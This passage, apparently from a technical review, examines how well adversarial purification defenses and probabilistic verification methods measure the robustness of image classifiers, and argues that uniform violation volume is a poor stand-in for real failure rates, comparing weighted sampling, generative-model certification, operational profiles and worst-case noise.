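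A more ambitious defense is to repair the input. Defense-GAN, a method from 2018, replaces each input x̃ with the closest image that a generative model can produce before the network classifies it. Stutz and colleagues used the same projection to measure distances from the manifold. A perfect projection removes an adversarial change that is perpendicular to the manifold. But it doesn't change images that the generative model can produce, so an attacker can still succeed by finding one that the network misclassifies. The projection also damages natural images that the generative model can't reproduce. Adaptive attacks, which take the defense into account, soon defeated Defense-GAN in many cases.

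Newer methods use diffusion models. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes DiffPure as the standard diffusion-based defense for images. It mixes the input with a moderate amount of noise,

noisy image = √a × x̃ + √(1 − a) × noise,

with a between 0 and 1, and then lets the diffusion model remove the noise step by step. The noise is supposed to drown out the adversarial change, and the model then fills in a plausible picture. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a similar defense that uses image compression instead.

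Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that DiffPure moves adversarial examples further from the original photographs instead of recovering them. On CIFAR-10, the distance was about 1.1 before purification and 3.6 afterwards. The random noise inside the purifier caused most of this movement.

Keeping that noise the same from run to run let Liu and Wei see how purification helps. Images that started about 1.0 from a photograph ended up only 0.24 from their common center, so the purifier had removed most of the differences between them. It mainly reduced off-manifold differences and largely preserved on-manifold ones. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) similarly reports that purifiers rarely restore the original input and more often smooth or redirect the change made to it.

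Measuring how well purification resists an attacker has been difficult because an attack needs the gradient through the whole chain of denoising steps. Computing that gradient takes a lot of memory, so early tests used approximations. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) computes the exact gradient with much less memory by storing the image after each step and recomputing the steps one at a time. The paper also tests purifiers that use an energy-based model, which assigns low energy to plausible images and moves the input toward them.

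Other attackers use smooth, low-frequency changes, which look more like natural variation and are harder for a denoiser to remove. *TARO* (2026) applies such an attack to several purifiers. The table gives their remaining accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Purifier | Attack | Accuracy under attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Approximate gradients | 70.64% | Liu and Wei |
| DiffPure | Full gradients, averaged over random draws | About 46% | Liu and Wei |
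| Diffusion | Attacker controls for the random draws | 16.8% | Liu and Wei |
| Continuous diffusion | Exact gradients | 42.75% | Du and colleagues |
| Discrete diffusion | Exact gradients | 35.29% | Du and colleagues |
| Energy-based | Exact gradients | 6.08% | Du and colleagues |
| A DiffPure variant | Low-frequency changes | 0.0% | *TARO* |

Liu and Wei collected the first three figures from earlier papers. The 16.8% is pessimistic for most real systems, because an attacker usually can't know the purifier's random numbers. But attackers can often try again with new random numbers, and an attacker who puts a patch on a road sign gets another try with every frame. The low-frequency attack doesn't stay within the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel value, so its result isn't directly comparable with the others.

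Defenders continue to report better results. A new purifier in *TARO* held up much better than the standard ones against the low-frequency attack. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 66.23% for a purifier that uses no unpredictable randomness, but its test approximated the purifier's gradient. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, a common shortcut, which treats the purifier as if it left the image unchanged, works for simple blurring but poorly for diffusion. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports that even AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion purifiers. A test with exact gradients might therefore give a lower accuracy than 66.23%.

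Repairs that take less computation do worse. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defenses for AI agents that read web pages as images. With JPEG compression, the agents' accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who didn't know about the defense and 8.3% against one who did.

Purification helps, since an undefended CIFAR-10 network kept only 5.39% accuracy under Xiao and colleagues' pixel attack. But the 35% to 46% accuracy with purification is still well below the 71% of a robust network in Salvatore and colleagues' comparison, so off-manifold failures remain a problem for systems that purify their inputs.

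### Do the failures carry over to other networks?

An attacker without access to a network has to find failures on another network and hope they transfer, as Wang and colleagues did with the road signs. If off-manifold failures were unique to each network, keeping a network secret would be a reasonable defense.

In 2023, Chen and Liu, in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, argued that off-manifold examples play the major role in transfer. In their model, a network for two classes computes

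f(x) = b(x) × (r − dist(x, M)) / (r + dist(x, M)),

and its answer is the sign of f(x). The factor b(x) is positive if x is closer to what the network has learned about one class and negative if it is closer to the other. The fraction is positive within a distance r of the manifold M and negative beyond it. So a network with the right b is correct on the manifold, but its answer flips once an input is more than r away.

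If two networks have the same M and r, an off-manifold step that flips one network's answer usually flips the other's too, because both fractions change sign at the same place. Chen and Liu prove that under these conditions every adversarial example transfers if it starts from an image in the part of the data that the first network has learned, even if that network mislabels the image. This would explain why attackers can succeed with a poor copy of the target network.

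The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the two networks fail at the same distance from the manifold. When Chen and Liu replace the formula with ReLU networks that approximate it, they can prove only that the target becomes less confident, not that its answer changes. The networks in their proof also grow exponentially in size with the number of pixel values.

Liu and colleagues argue instead that attacks transfer worse when they drift off the manifold, because different networks agree only near the data. Their method, which pulls the image back toward the manifold, improved the transfer of ten existing attacks to 12 other networks. But it also chooses the starting point of each attack by testing it on slightly varied copies of the first network. That could improve transfer by itself, so the overall improvement doesn't settle whether staying near the manifold helps.

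The two papers may both be right, but about different pairs of networks. In *ARMOR*, a digital patch computed on one detector lowered the confidence of a fine-tuned version of the same detector from 0.96 to 0.36. It lowered the confidence of a smaller detector with a different design only from 0.66 to 0.55. A fine-tuned network starts from the weights of the original, so it probably inherits many of its off-manifold failures. Stevinson and colleagues' small networks likewise shared more failures when their features were arranged similarly. Shared failures are a practical concern because many companies build on the same public networks.

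### Does their volume measure how much they matter?

Off-manifold failures may matter for safety even if their volume doesn't measure how much. *Motivating the Rules of the Game* includes a disagreement about this among its coauthors. Most of them write that a classifier with errors in a larger volume of the inputs available to the attacker should "intuitively" be easier to attack. In a separate passage, Ian Goodfellow replies that the volume of errors is irrelevant in most cases. For security, he thinks it matters more whether attackers can find the errors easily, repeat them and use them against many networks.

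His example is the fast gradient sign method, which makes every pixel value slightly larger or smaller, depending on which raises the loss. It produces a single point for each photograph, and a single point has no volume. Most undefended networks are very likely to misclassify that point.

If network A fails on every input where network B fails, and on others as well, then A has the larger volume of violating inputs and can't be harder to attack. But A can also have the larger volume without failing on the same inputs as B. For example, A could fail on half of all static and nowhere else, while B fails only on photographs with a particular sticker. A's violation rate would be vastly higher, but an attacker who printed the sticker could fool only B.

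As with the patch box, volume measures how often an attacker would succeed by guessing blindly. But it doesn't measure how likely a thief is to unlock a stolen phone if he has a photograph of the owner, or can use a similar phone to search for an image that works.

Testing only random inputs can miss failures that an optimized attack finds. In *ARMOR*'s drone footage of a parking lot, a random patch on the cars lowered a fine-tuned detector's average confidence from 0.94 to 0.93. A patch optimized against the same detector lowered it to 0.43, below the usual detection threshold of 0.50.

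A designer can also reduce the volume of failures enormously without making a system safer. In the traffic-light box, for example, the system could compress each image and reject it unless the file shrinks by more than 100 bits. This would reject nearly all static, so the violation rate of the whole system would be below about 10^−30, whatever the network does. Nearly every photograph with a sticker or a faint adversarial change would still pass the check, and the network would still misclassify it.

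## What could be measured in place of uniform volume?

Any replacement for the violation rate needs some information about the inputs the network receives in use. The smallest change is to keep drawing random points from the input box but count some more than others.

### Weighting the samples

Björklund and colleagues note that the volume estimates of their verification method, PREMAP2, and of related methods are uniform by default. They therefore let the user supply a weight function w, which gives each input a number of zero or more. For n random points from the box, the weighted violation rate is

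Σᵢ w(xᵢ) × v(xᵢ) / Σᵢ w(xᵢ),

where v(xᵢ) is 1 if xᵢ breaks the property and 0 if it doesn't. If w is proportional to the density of the inputs in use, this approaches the true probability of failure as n grows. The weights don't have to add up to 1, so the user only needs to know how much more common one input is than another.

The catch is that uneven weights waste samples. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative as the weighted ones:

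n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ².

If 1,000 samples all have a weight of 1, n_eff is 1,000. If one sample has a weight of 1 and the other 999 have a weight of 0.0001, the weights add up to 1.0999 and their squares to about 1.00001, so n_eff is about 1.2. The sample with a weight of 1 then largely determines the result, because the weighted rate is at least about 91% if that sample is a violation and at most about 9% if it isn't.

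The weights for natural images over a pixel box would be far more uneven. For large samples, n/n_eff approaches the average squared density ratio over the box, so for 64 × 64 grayscale photographs we would need at least about 10^4,670 random images for each effective one.

The formula doesn't always reveal the problem. Suppose w is 1 on a tiny set that contains the natural images and the same very small value everywhere else. A million random images would all miss the set and get equal weights, so n_eff would be the full 1,000,000 and the weighted rate would equal the uniform one.

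### Patches with realistic brightness

Weighting inputs is more practical for a box in which only a small patch varies. PREMAP2 looks for the part of such a box where the network is provably right. It computes a linear lower bound on the correct class's lead over its rivals, so the network is certain to be right wherever that bound is positive. The proven region is often small at first, because linear bounds are loose for a ReLU unit that may be either on or off. PREMAP2 then splits the box into the part where one such unit is on and the part where it is off, and computes new bounds for each. The network is provably right on every input in the resulting region, but PREMAP2 still estimates the region's volume from random samples.

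Björklund and colleagues put patches at random positions on photographs of traffic signs, house numbers and CIFAR-10 objects. They tested whether PREMAP2 could prove, within ten minutes, that the network's answer stays the same for 90% of the fillings (choices of pixel values for the patch) that leave it unchanged. On the traffic signs, PREMAP2 succeeded for 85% of patches with a fully connected network and 70% with a small convolutional one, compared with 50% and 36% for its predecessor. Most fillings left the answer unchanged, so the violation rates in these boxes of possible fillings were typically close to zero.

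These runs used uniform weights. In a separate test with a dark photograph of a sign, Björklund and colleagues gave less weight to fillings brighter than the scene. If b is the brightness of a pixel in the patch and b_max that of the brightest pixel in the photograph, the weight is the product over the patch's pixels of

1 − max(0, b − b_max) / (1 − b_max).

The effective sample size was at least 0.3n for every patch, well above the suggested warning level of 0.01n. But this doesn't carry over to whole images. If a 16-pixel patch has an effective share of 0.3, the same kind of weight on all 1,024 pixels of the image (64 patches) would have a share of 0.3^64, or about 10^−33.

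These weights assume that real patches are no brighter than their surroundings. A single pure white pixel reduces a filling's weight to zero, so the weighted rate nearly ignores reflectors and lamps. Björklund and colleagues keep such fillings in the box because an attacker might use them, and a proof for a region still covers them. The weights also treat each pixel separately, so a typical filling is still colored static, only darker, and doesn't look like dirt or a sticker.

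Their other test of weights used no images. It weighted inputs by a statistical model of the population to check whether two small networks predict high incomes equally often for men and women. The effective sample size was only about 4% to 7% of n, even with three or five input variables. It was smaller still with the wider limits from an earlier study, so they narrowed the box to roughly the range of the dataset. The results therefore leave out people with more extreme values.

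For the smaller network, PREMAP2 could describe the region exactly, but its estimate for men varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.015. We would expect about this much variation, because its 10,000 starting samples had an effective sample size of only about 690. For the larger network, PREMAP2 estimated that 51.1% to 53.2% of women and 66.9% to 68.5% of men get a high prediction. Björklund and colleagues conclude that the gap always exceeds their limit of 0.15, but these average bounds put it between 0.137 and 0.174, so it could be within the limit.

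A verifier can use the probabilities of whole regions instead of weighted samples. Li and colleagues use samples only to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. Their method then divides the input space with regression trees and refines the regions according to their probability to produce a guaranteed range. This removes the sampling error, but the range is only as accurate as the distribution the user supplied.

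### Drawing images from a generative model

With a generative model, nobody has to search pixel space for natural images, because almost every sample should already look like one. Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, use this to define a global form of robustness. Let G_c be a generator for images of class c, and let its latent vector z follow a standard normal distribution. A classifier C is (ε, δ)-robust if, for every class c,

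Pr( C(G_c(z′)) = c for all z′ within ε of z ) ≥ 1 − δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier must correctly label a randomly generated image and all its neighbors within distance ε in latent space. If ε is zero, the condition covers only the generated image, and Fijalkow and Gupta call a classifier that meets it δ-correct.

We can estimate δ-correctness to within about one percentage point from 10,000 generated images. The table gives some of their results for MNIST, as the percentage of images with the right label. One generator was trained on the standard digits, and the other on a larger set that also included rotated, sheared and shifted digits.

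| Classifier | Test set | Standard generator | Generator with altered digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, standard training | 99.79 | 98.89 | 92.82 |
| Large, standard training | 99.80 | 99.38 | 93.80 |
| Large, trained on altered digits | 99.84 | 99.25 | 97.66 |
| Adversarially trained | 99.6 | 98.87 | 93.17 |

These networks perform almost equally on the test set but differ under the second generator. The score also depends on the generator's training data. Adding altered digits to that data lowered the score of the standard networks by about six points. Fijalkow and Gupta infer that the choice of generator matters little, because two generators trained on separate halves of a dataset gave similar results, but both halves came from the same source.

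The adversarially trained network did no better than the ordinary ones. Xiao and colleagues found that adversarial training can make an MNIST network far more resistant to pixel attacks, but this measure doesn't detect the improvement.

The labels aren't entirely reliable either. Five people looked at 100 generated digits and correctly identified 96. The other four were unrecognizable or looked like a different digit. If about 4% of the images have no clear label, a classifier that matches the generator's labels 99% of the time must be counted as correct on some of those images.

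Fijalkow and Gupta did not prove (ε, δ)-robustness for any network. Checking all neighbors of one latent vector took between dozens of seconds and a few minutes, and an estimate needs tens of thousands of checks. They searched for counterexamples instead and found some in less than a minute.

### Proofs along a line

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, obtained proofs, but for a much smaller set of inputs. Their method, ApproxLine, follows a line segment between two latent vectors through a decoder and then a classifier. Each ReLU layer can bend the segment into a chain of shorter pieces. ApproxLine weights each piece by its share of the original segment.

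The number of pieces can grow quickly, so ApproxLine replaces each group of short neighboring pieces with a box that contains them and has their total weight. The combined weight of the pieces and boxes that certainly satisfy the property is a lower bound on the probability that it holds, and the combined weight of those that might satisfy it is an upper bound. Both bounds are guaranteed for a latent vector drawn uniformly from the segment.

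The experiments used a decoder with 74,128 units that produced 64 × 64 pictures of faces, and a second network that detected 40 attributes such as "bald" or "young". For 100 pairs of photographs, each pair showing one celebrity with matching attributes, the upper and lower bounds on the average probability of consistent answers were less than 0.002 apart. In another test, the segment ran from a face to its mirror image, so that the head appeared to turn. At least 32 of the 40 attributes provably stayed the same along the whole segment. Adding a mustache to a face provably left 30 attributes unchanged. The answer for "no beard" stayed the same on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the segment.

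These results are very precise, but they cover a very small set, because a line segment has no volume in a latent space of 32 or 64 dimensions. They also assume a uniform distribution along the segment, and the result can change if we use different coordinates for the same images.

Suppose a latent variable t between 0 and 1 turns a head by 90° × t, and the network fails beyond 60°. Then it fails on a third of the range of t. Another decoder might produce the same set of pictures but turn the head by 90° × t². With that decoder, the network fails only when t is above 0.816, which is 18% of the range. To choose between 33% and 18%, we need to know how often heads appear at each angle.

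Uniform volume in a latent space with many dimensions has the original problem too. A generator with 64 standard normal latent variables is trained on vectors whose length is nearly always between 6 and 10, but a point drawn uniformly from the box with limits −3 and 3 typically has a length of about 13.9. Vectors that long almost never occur in training, so the generator's output for them may not look like anything recognizable. Volume in latent space therefore doesn't necessarily measure behavior on natural images.

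### Directions, boxes and cameras

Later methods handle more kinds of change, though all depend on a learned model. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, adjust the latent space so that different changes, such as opening the eyes or adding rain, correspond to perpendicular directions. Their method starts from one image and moves along the direction for the desired change, whereas Mirman and colleagues interpolate between two images. The altered images again lie on a segment, so a verifier can check them exactly.

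Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications*, gave the classifier and the generator a shared encoder, so a verifier only has to follow a set of latent vectors through the last part of the classifier, without going through pixels. This made the method practical for ImageNet, chest X-rays, faces and towers. On ImageNet, the networks tolerated 25% larger changes than networks with pixel-based certified training did, at the same verified accuracy of 88%. But the proof begins after the encoder, so it doesn't cover a small pixel change that makes the encoder produce the wrong latent vector.

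*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) certifies networks by adding Gaussian noise to the latent vector and combining the answers. The combined answer is guaranteed to stay the same for every latent change up to a certain length, but this guarantee doesn't apply to a single run of the original network.

Much of the recent work is about vehicles and robots that steer by camera. A verifier cannot calculate what a real camera will see, so researchers replace the camera with a generator that produces an image for each position. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) checks a driving network on whole regions of latent space, including images with changed brightness and motion blur. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) follows the controller over time, but only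 with fairly low-resolution grayscale images and a small latent space. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* includes a benchmark in which a generator produces an image of a vehicle at a given distance and another network estimates that distance. The images have at most 64 × 64 pixels, and each test covers only small ranges of the distance and the latent variables.

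*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) points out that developers design latent variables to make generated images diverse, while a verifier needs a small set of physically plausible images. Removing the variation makes the proof easier but leaves out things a real camera would see. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) criticizes some earlier camera models for this omission and treats the camera as a generator with random latent variables. It also notes that the guarantee holds for the real system only to the extent that the model is faithful.

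*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) quantifies part of this condition. An encoder turns images into latent vectors, and a mixture of Gaussian distributions approximates where those vectors lie. If the mismatch between the true and fitted distributions is at most ε, the certified accuracy falls by at most √(ε/2). This bound has the same form as a standard inequality in which ε is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up over independent dimensions. Even a close fit in every dimension, with a mismatch of 0.01 in each of 64, would then give ε = 0.64, and certified accuracy could fall by as much as 57 percentage points.

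None of these guarantees covers images that the generator cannot produce. Kindermans and Staats' network could therefore score as highly reliable on a latent-space measure, even though it was very vulnerable to pixel attacks. The generator may also miss some rare natural scenes, and a proof over its output would not show that they were missing.

### Weighting tests by expected use

Engineers can avoid modeling images altogether by testing on real ones and weighting the results by how often each kind of input occurs. Reliability engineers call this information an operational profile. If the inputs fall into K groups, and group k makes up a share pₖ of use and has a failure rate of fₖ, then

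probability of failure = p₁f₁ + … + p_K f_K.

Suppose a traffic-light classifier fails on 1% of daytime photographs, 4% at night and 40% in snow, and the test set has 1,000 photographs of each. Its unweighted test error is 15%. If 70% of actual use is by day, 30% is at night and none is in snow, the error weighted by use is 1.9%. The effective sample size is 1,724 out of 3,000, so weighting wastes less than half of the data. Weighting works here because the test set already consists of real photographs and only their mix needs correcting, whereas a uniform sample of inputs would be almost entirely static.

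*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) shows how much the mix of questions can change a score. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. With four questions of the first kind for every one of the second, the weighted score is 83.8%. With the ratio reversed, it is 62.3%. The paper warns that a public dataset is only a proxy for actual use until somebody establishes how the two are related.

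Logs from operation can supply the shares, but a short log may miss a group. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) handles this with the imprecise Dirichlet model. If mₖ of the M inputs in the log belong to group k, the model limits that group's share to

mₖ/(M + s) ≤ pₖ ≤ (mₖ + s)/(M + s),

where s sets how cautious the estimate is. It is as if s more inputs had arrived and we didn't know which groups they belonged to.

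Suppose the log for the traffic-light classifier contains 70 daytime photographs, 30 nighttime photographs and none with snow. With s = 2, snow could make up between 0% and 2% of use, and the overall failure rate is between 1.9% and 2.6%. An estimate from the log alone would be 1.9%, and it would not show that snow might matter. The calculation with s = 2 still assumes that the future resembles the log, so its upper limit no longer applies if the car moves from Arizona to Norway.

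The groups themselves can hide failures. *More Agents, More Reliable?* requires inputs within a group to be interchangeable in difficulty. If "night" includes both lit streets and unlit roads, its failure rate also depends on how common each is within the group. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) shows that even attempts to use coarse records conservatively can lead to overly optimistic claims about reliability.

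Rare failures are also hard to rule out by sampling. Even if 10,000 representative photographs produce no errors, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million photographs without an error. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) adds conformal inference to a verification tool, for use on problems too hard to analyze exactly, but this method still depends on the sample. It uses sampled outputs to predict a range for new ones, and the prediction applies only to inputs that arise in the same way as the samples.

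An operational estimate also doesn't account for attackers unless the profile includes them, and it doesn't directly measure accidents. Zhao distinguishes systems that respond to occasional demands, such as an emergency shutdown, from those that run continuously, for which the failure rate per hour matters. If a car's camera system takes 30 pictures a second and fails independently on one in a million, it will fail about once every nine hours. Whether this is dangerous depends on how the rest of the car responds to one wrong answer.

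### Looking for the least favorable noise

Sometimes we know how large a disturbance can be but not how it is distributed, and the distribution can matter a lot. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*, a 2025 paper, tested a small network for 8 × 8 images of digits. The network made no mistakes when the disturbances were uniform or normal, but it did make some when they followed a heavy-tailed distribution, in which large values are more common.

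Wang and colleagues call their measure for the least favorable noise non-parametric probabilistic robustness. For a classifier h, an image x with the correct label y and a set 𝒫 of permitted noise distributions, it is

min over ω in 𝒫 of Pr( h(x + noise) = y ), with the noise drawn from ω.

(Strictly, it is the greatest lower bound, since there may be no single worst distribution.) Every ω must keep the noise within a fixed limit. The overall score is the average over the data distribution.

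Nobody can search all distributions, so Wang and colleagues trained a mixture of a few Gaussians to make the classifier fail. The mixture produces a coarse pattern, which they enlarge to image size and squeeze into the permitted range. In some versions, small neural networks adapt the mixture to the image or its label. They trained the mixture on one set of images and tested it on another, using only images the classifier had labeled correctly without noise.

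The table gives the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Each figure is the percentage of answers that remained correct. The learned noise is a mixture of seven Gaussians.

| Noise | Up to 4/255 | Up to 8/255 | Up to 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 99.71 | 99.30 | 97.26 |
| Learned, same for all images | 97.51 | 91.10 | 73.25 |
| Learned, depends on the label | 95.57 | 86.51 | 64.88 |
| Learned, depends on the image | 98.67 | 95.01 | 84.17 |
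| Learned, depends on both | 96.77 | 90.98 | 76.27 |
| Projected gradient descent | 34.91 | 6.33 | 0.05 |

In all 12 combinations of network and dataset tested, the learned noise did more damage than the standard kinds of random noise and much less than a deliberate attack. This is evidence that a score under uniform noise can be too optimistic. Smoothness may explain part of the difference, since uniform noise changes each pixel independently while enlarged noise changes whole areas together.

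But the score isn't a guaranteed minimum. A mixture that can vary with the image can also stay the same for every image, so its true minimum can't be higher than a fixed mixture's. Yet at 16/255 the search found 84.17% for the varying mixture and 73.25% for the fixed one. Similarly, the version that depends on both image and label should fool the network at least as well as the one that depends only on the label, but its score is more than 11 points higher. The search clearly missed worse distributions, so the real minimum is lower than 76.29%, Wang and colleagues' main result for this network.

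A better search might not be enough. With no limits on the distribution, the measure equals the result of the worst possible attack, and real sensor noise isn't that selective. Someone therefore has to decide how concentrated and how adaptable the noise may be. This is a weaker assumption than one exact distribution, but it still needs evidence from the sensor.

The measure also leaves out larger disturbances and mistakes on unaltered images. This ResNet-18 classified 87.72% of the test images correctly, so its score of 76.29% on those images corresponds to about 67% of all test images.

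*Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) offers an alternative with guarantees. The user describes what is known about each input and how the inputs depend on one another, and the method computes bounds that hold for every distribution consistent with that description. The bounds may be wide if the user knows little, but they don't depend on whether a search succeeded.

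### Where uniform volume still works

Uniform volume is still a reasonable measure when nobody interprets it as a failure rate. For example, Björklund and colleagues looked for the parts of an image that mattered to a network by moving a 4 × 4 patch across the image and measuring, at each position, what share of the patch's possible pixel values left the answer unchanged. No camera would produce most of these patches, but the positions can be compared because each gets the same treatment. In pictures that combined one traffic sign with three unrelated photographs, every patch that the method highlighted was in the quadrant with the sign. In about a fifth of cases, though, the method found no patch that could change the answer.

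A uniform rate is easier to defend when it covers only a few chosen quantities, such as rotation or brightness, because an engineer can check whether weighting their values equally is plausible. It is correct for an attacker who fills a patch at random and for uniformly distributed sensor errors.

In other cases, the effective sample size shows how much the choice of weights could matter. If r is the uniform violation rate, the covariance formula for the difference between the two rates implies that, for the same samples,

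|weighted rate − r| ≤ √( (n/n_eff − 1) × r × (1 − r) ).

If n_eff is 99% of n and the uniform rate is 20%, the weighted rate must be between 16% and 24%. If n_eff is 30% of n, a level that Björklund and colleagues regard as well supported for their patches, a uniform rate of 1% would be compatible with any weighted rate up to 16%.
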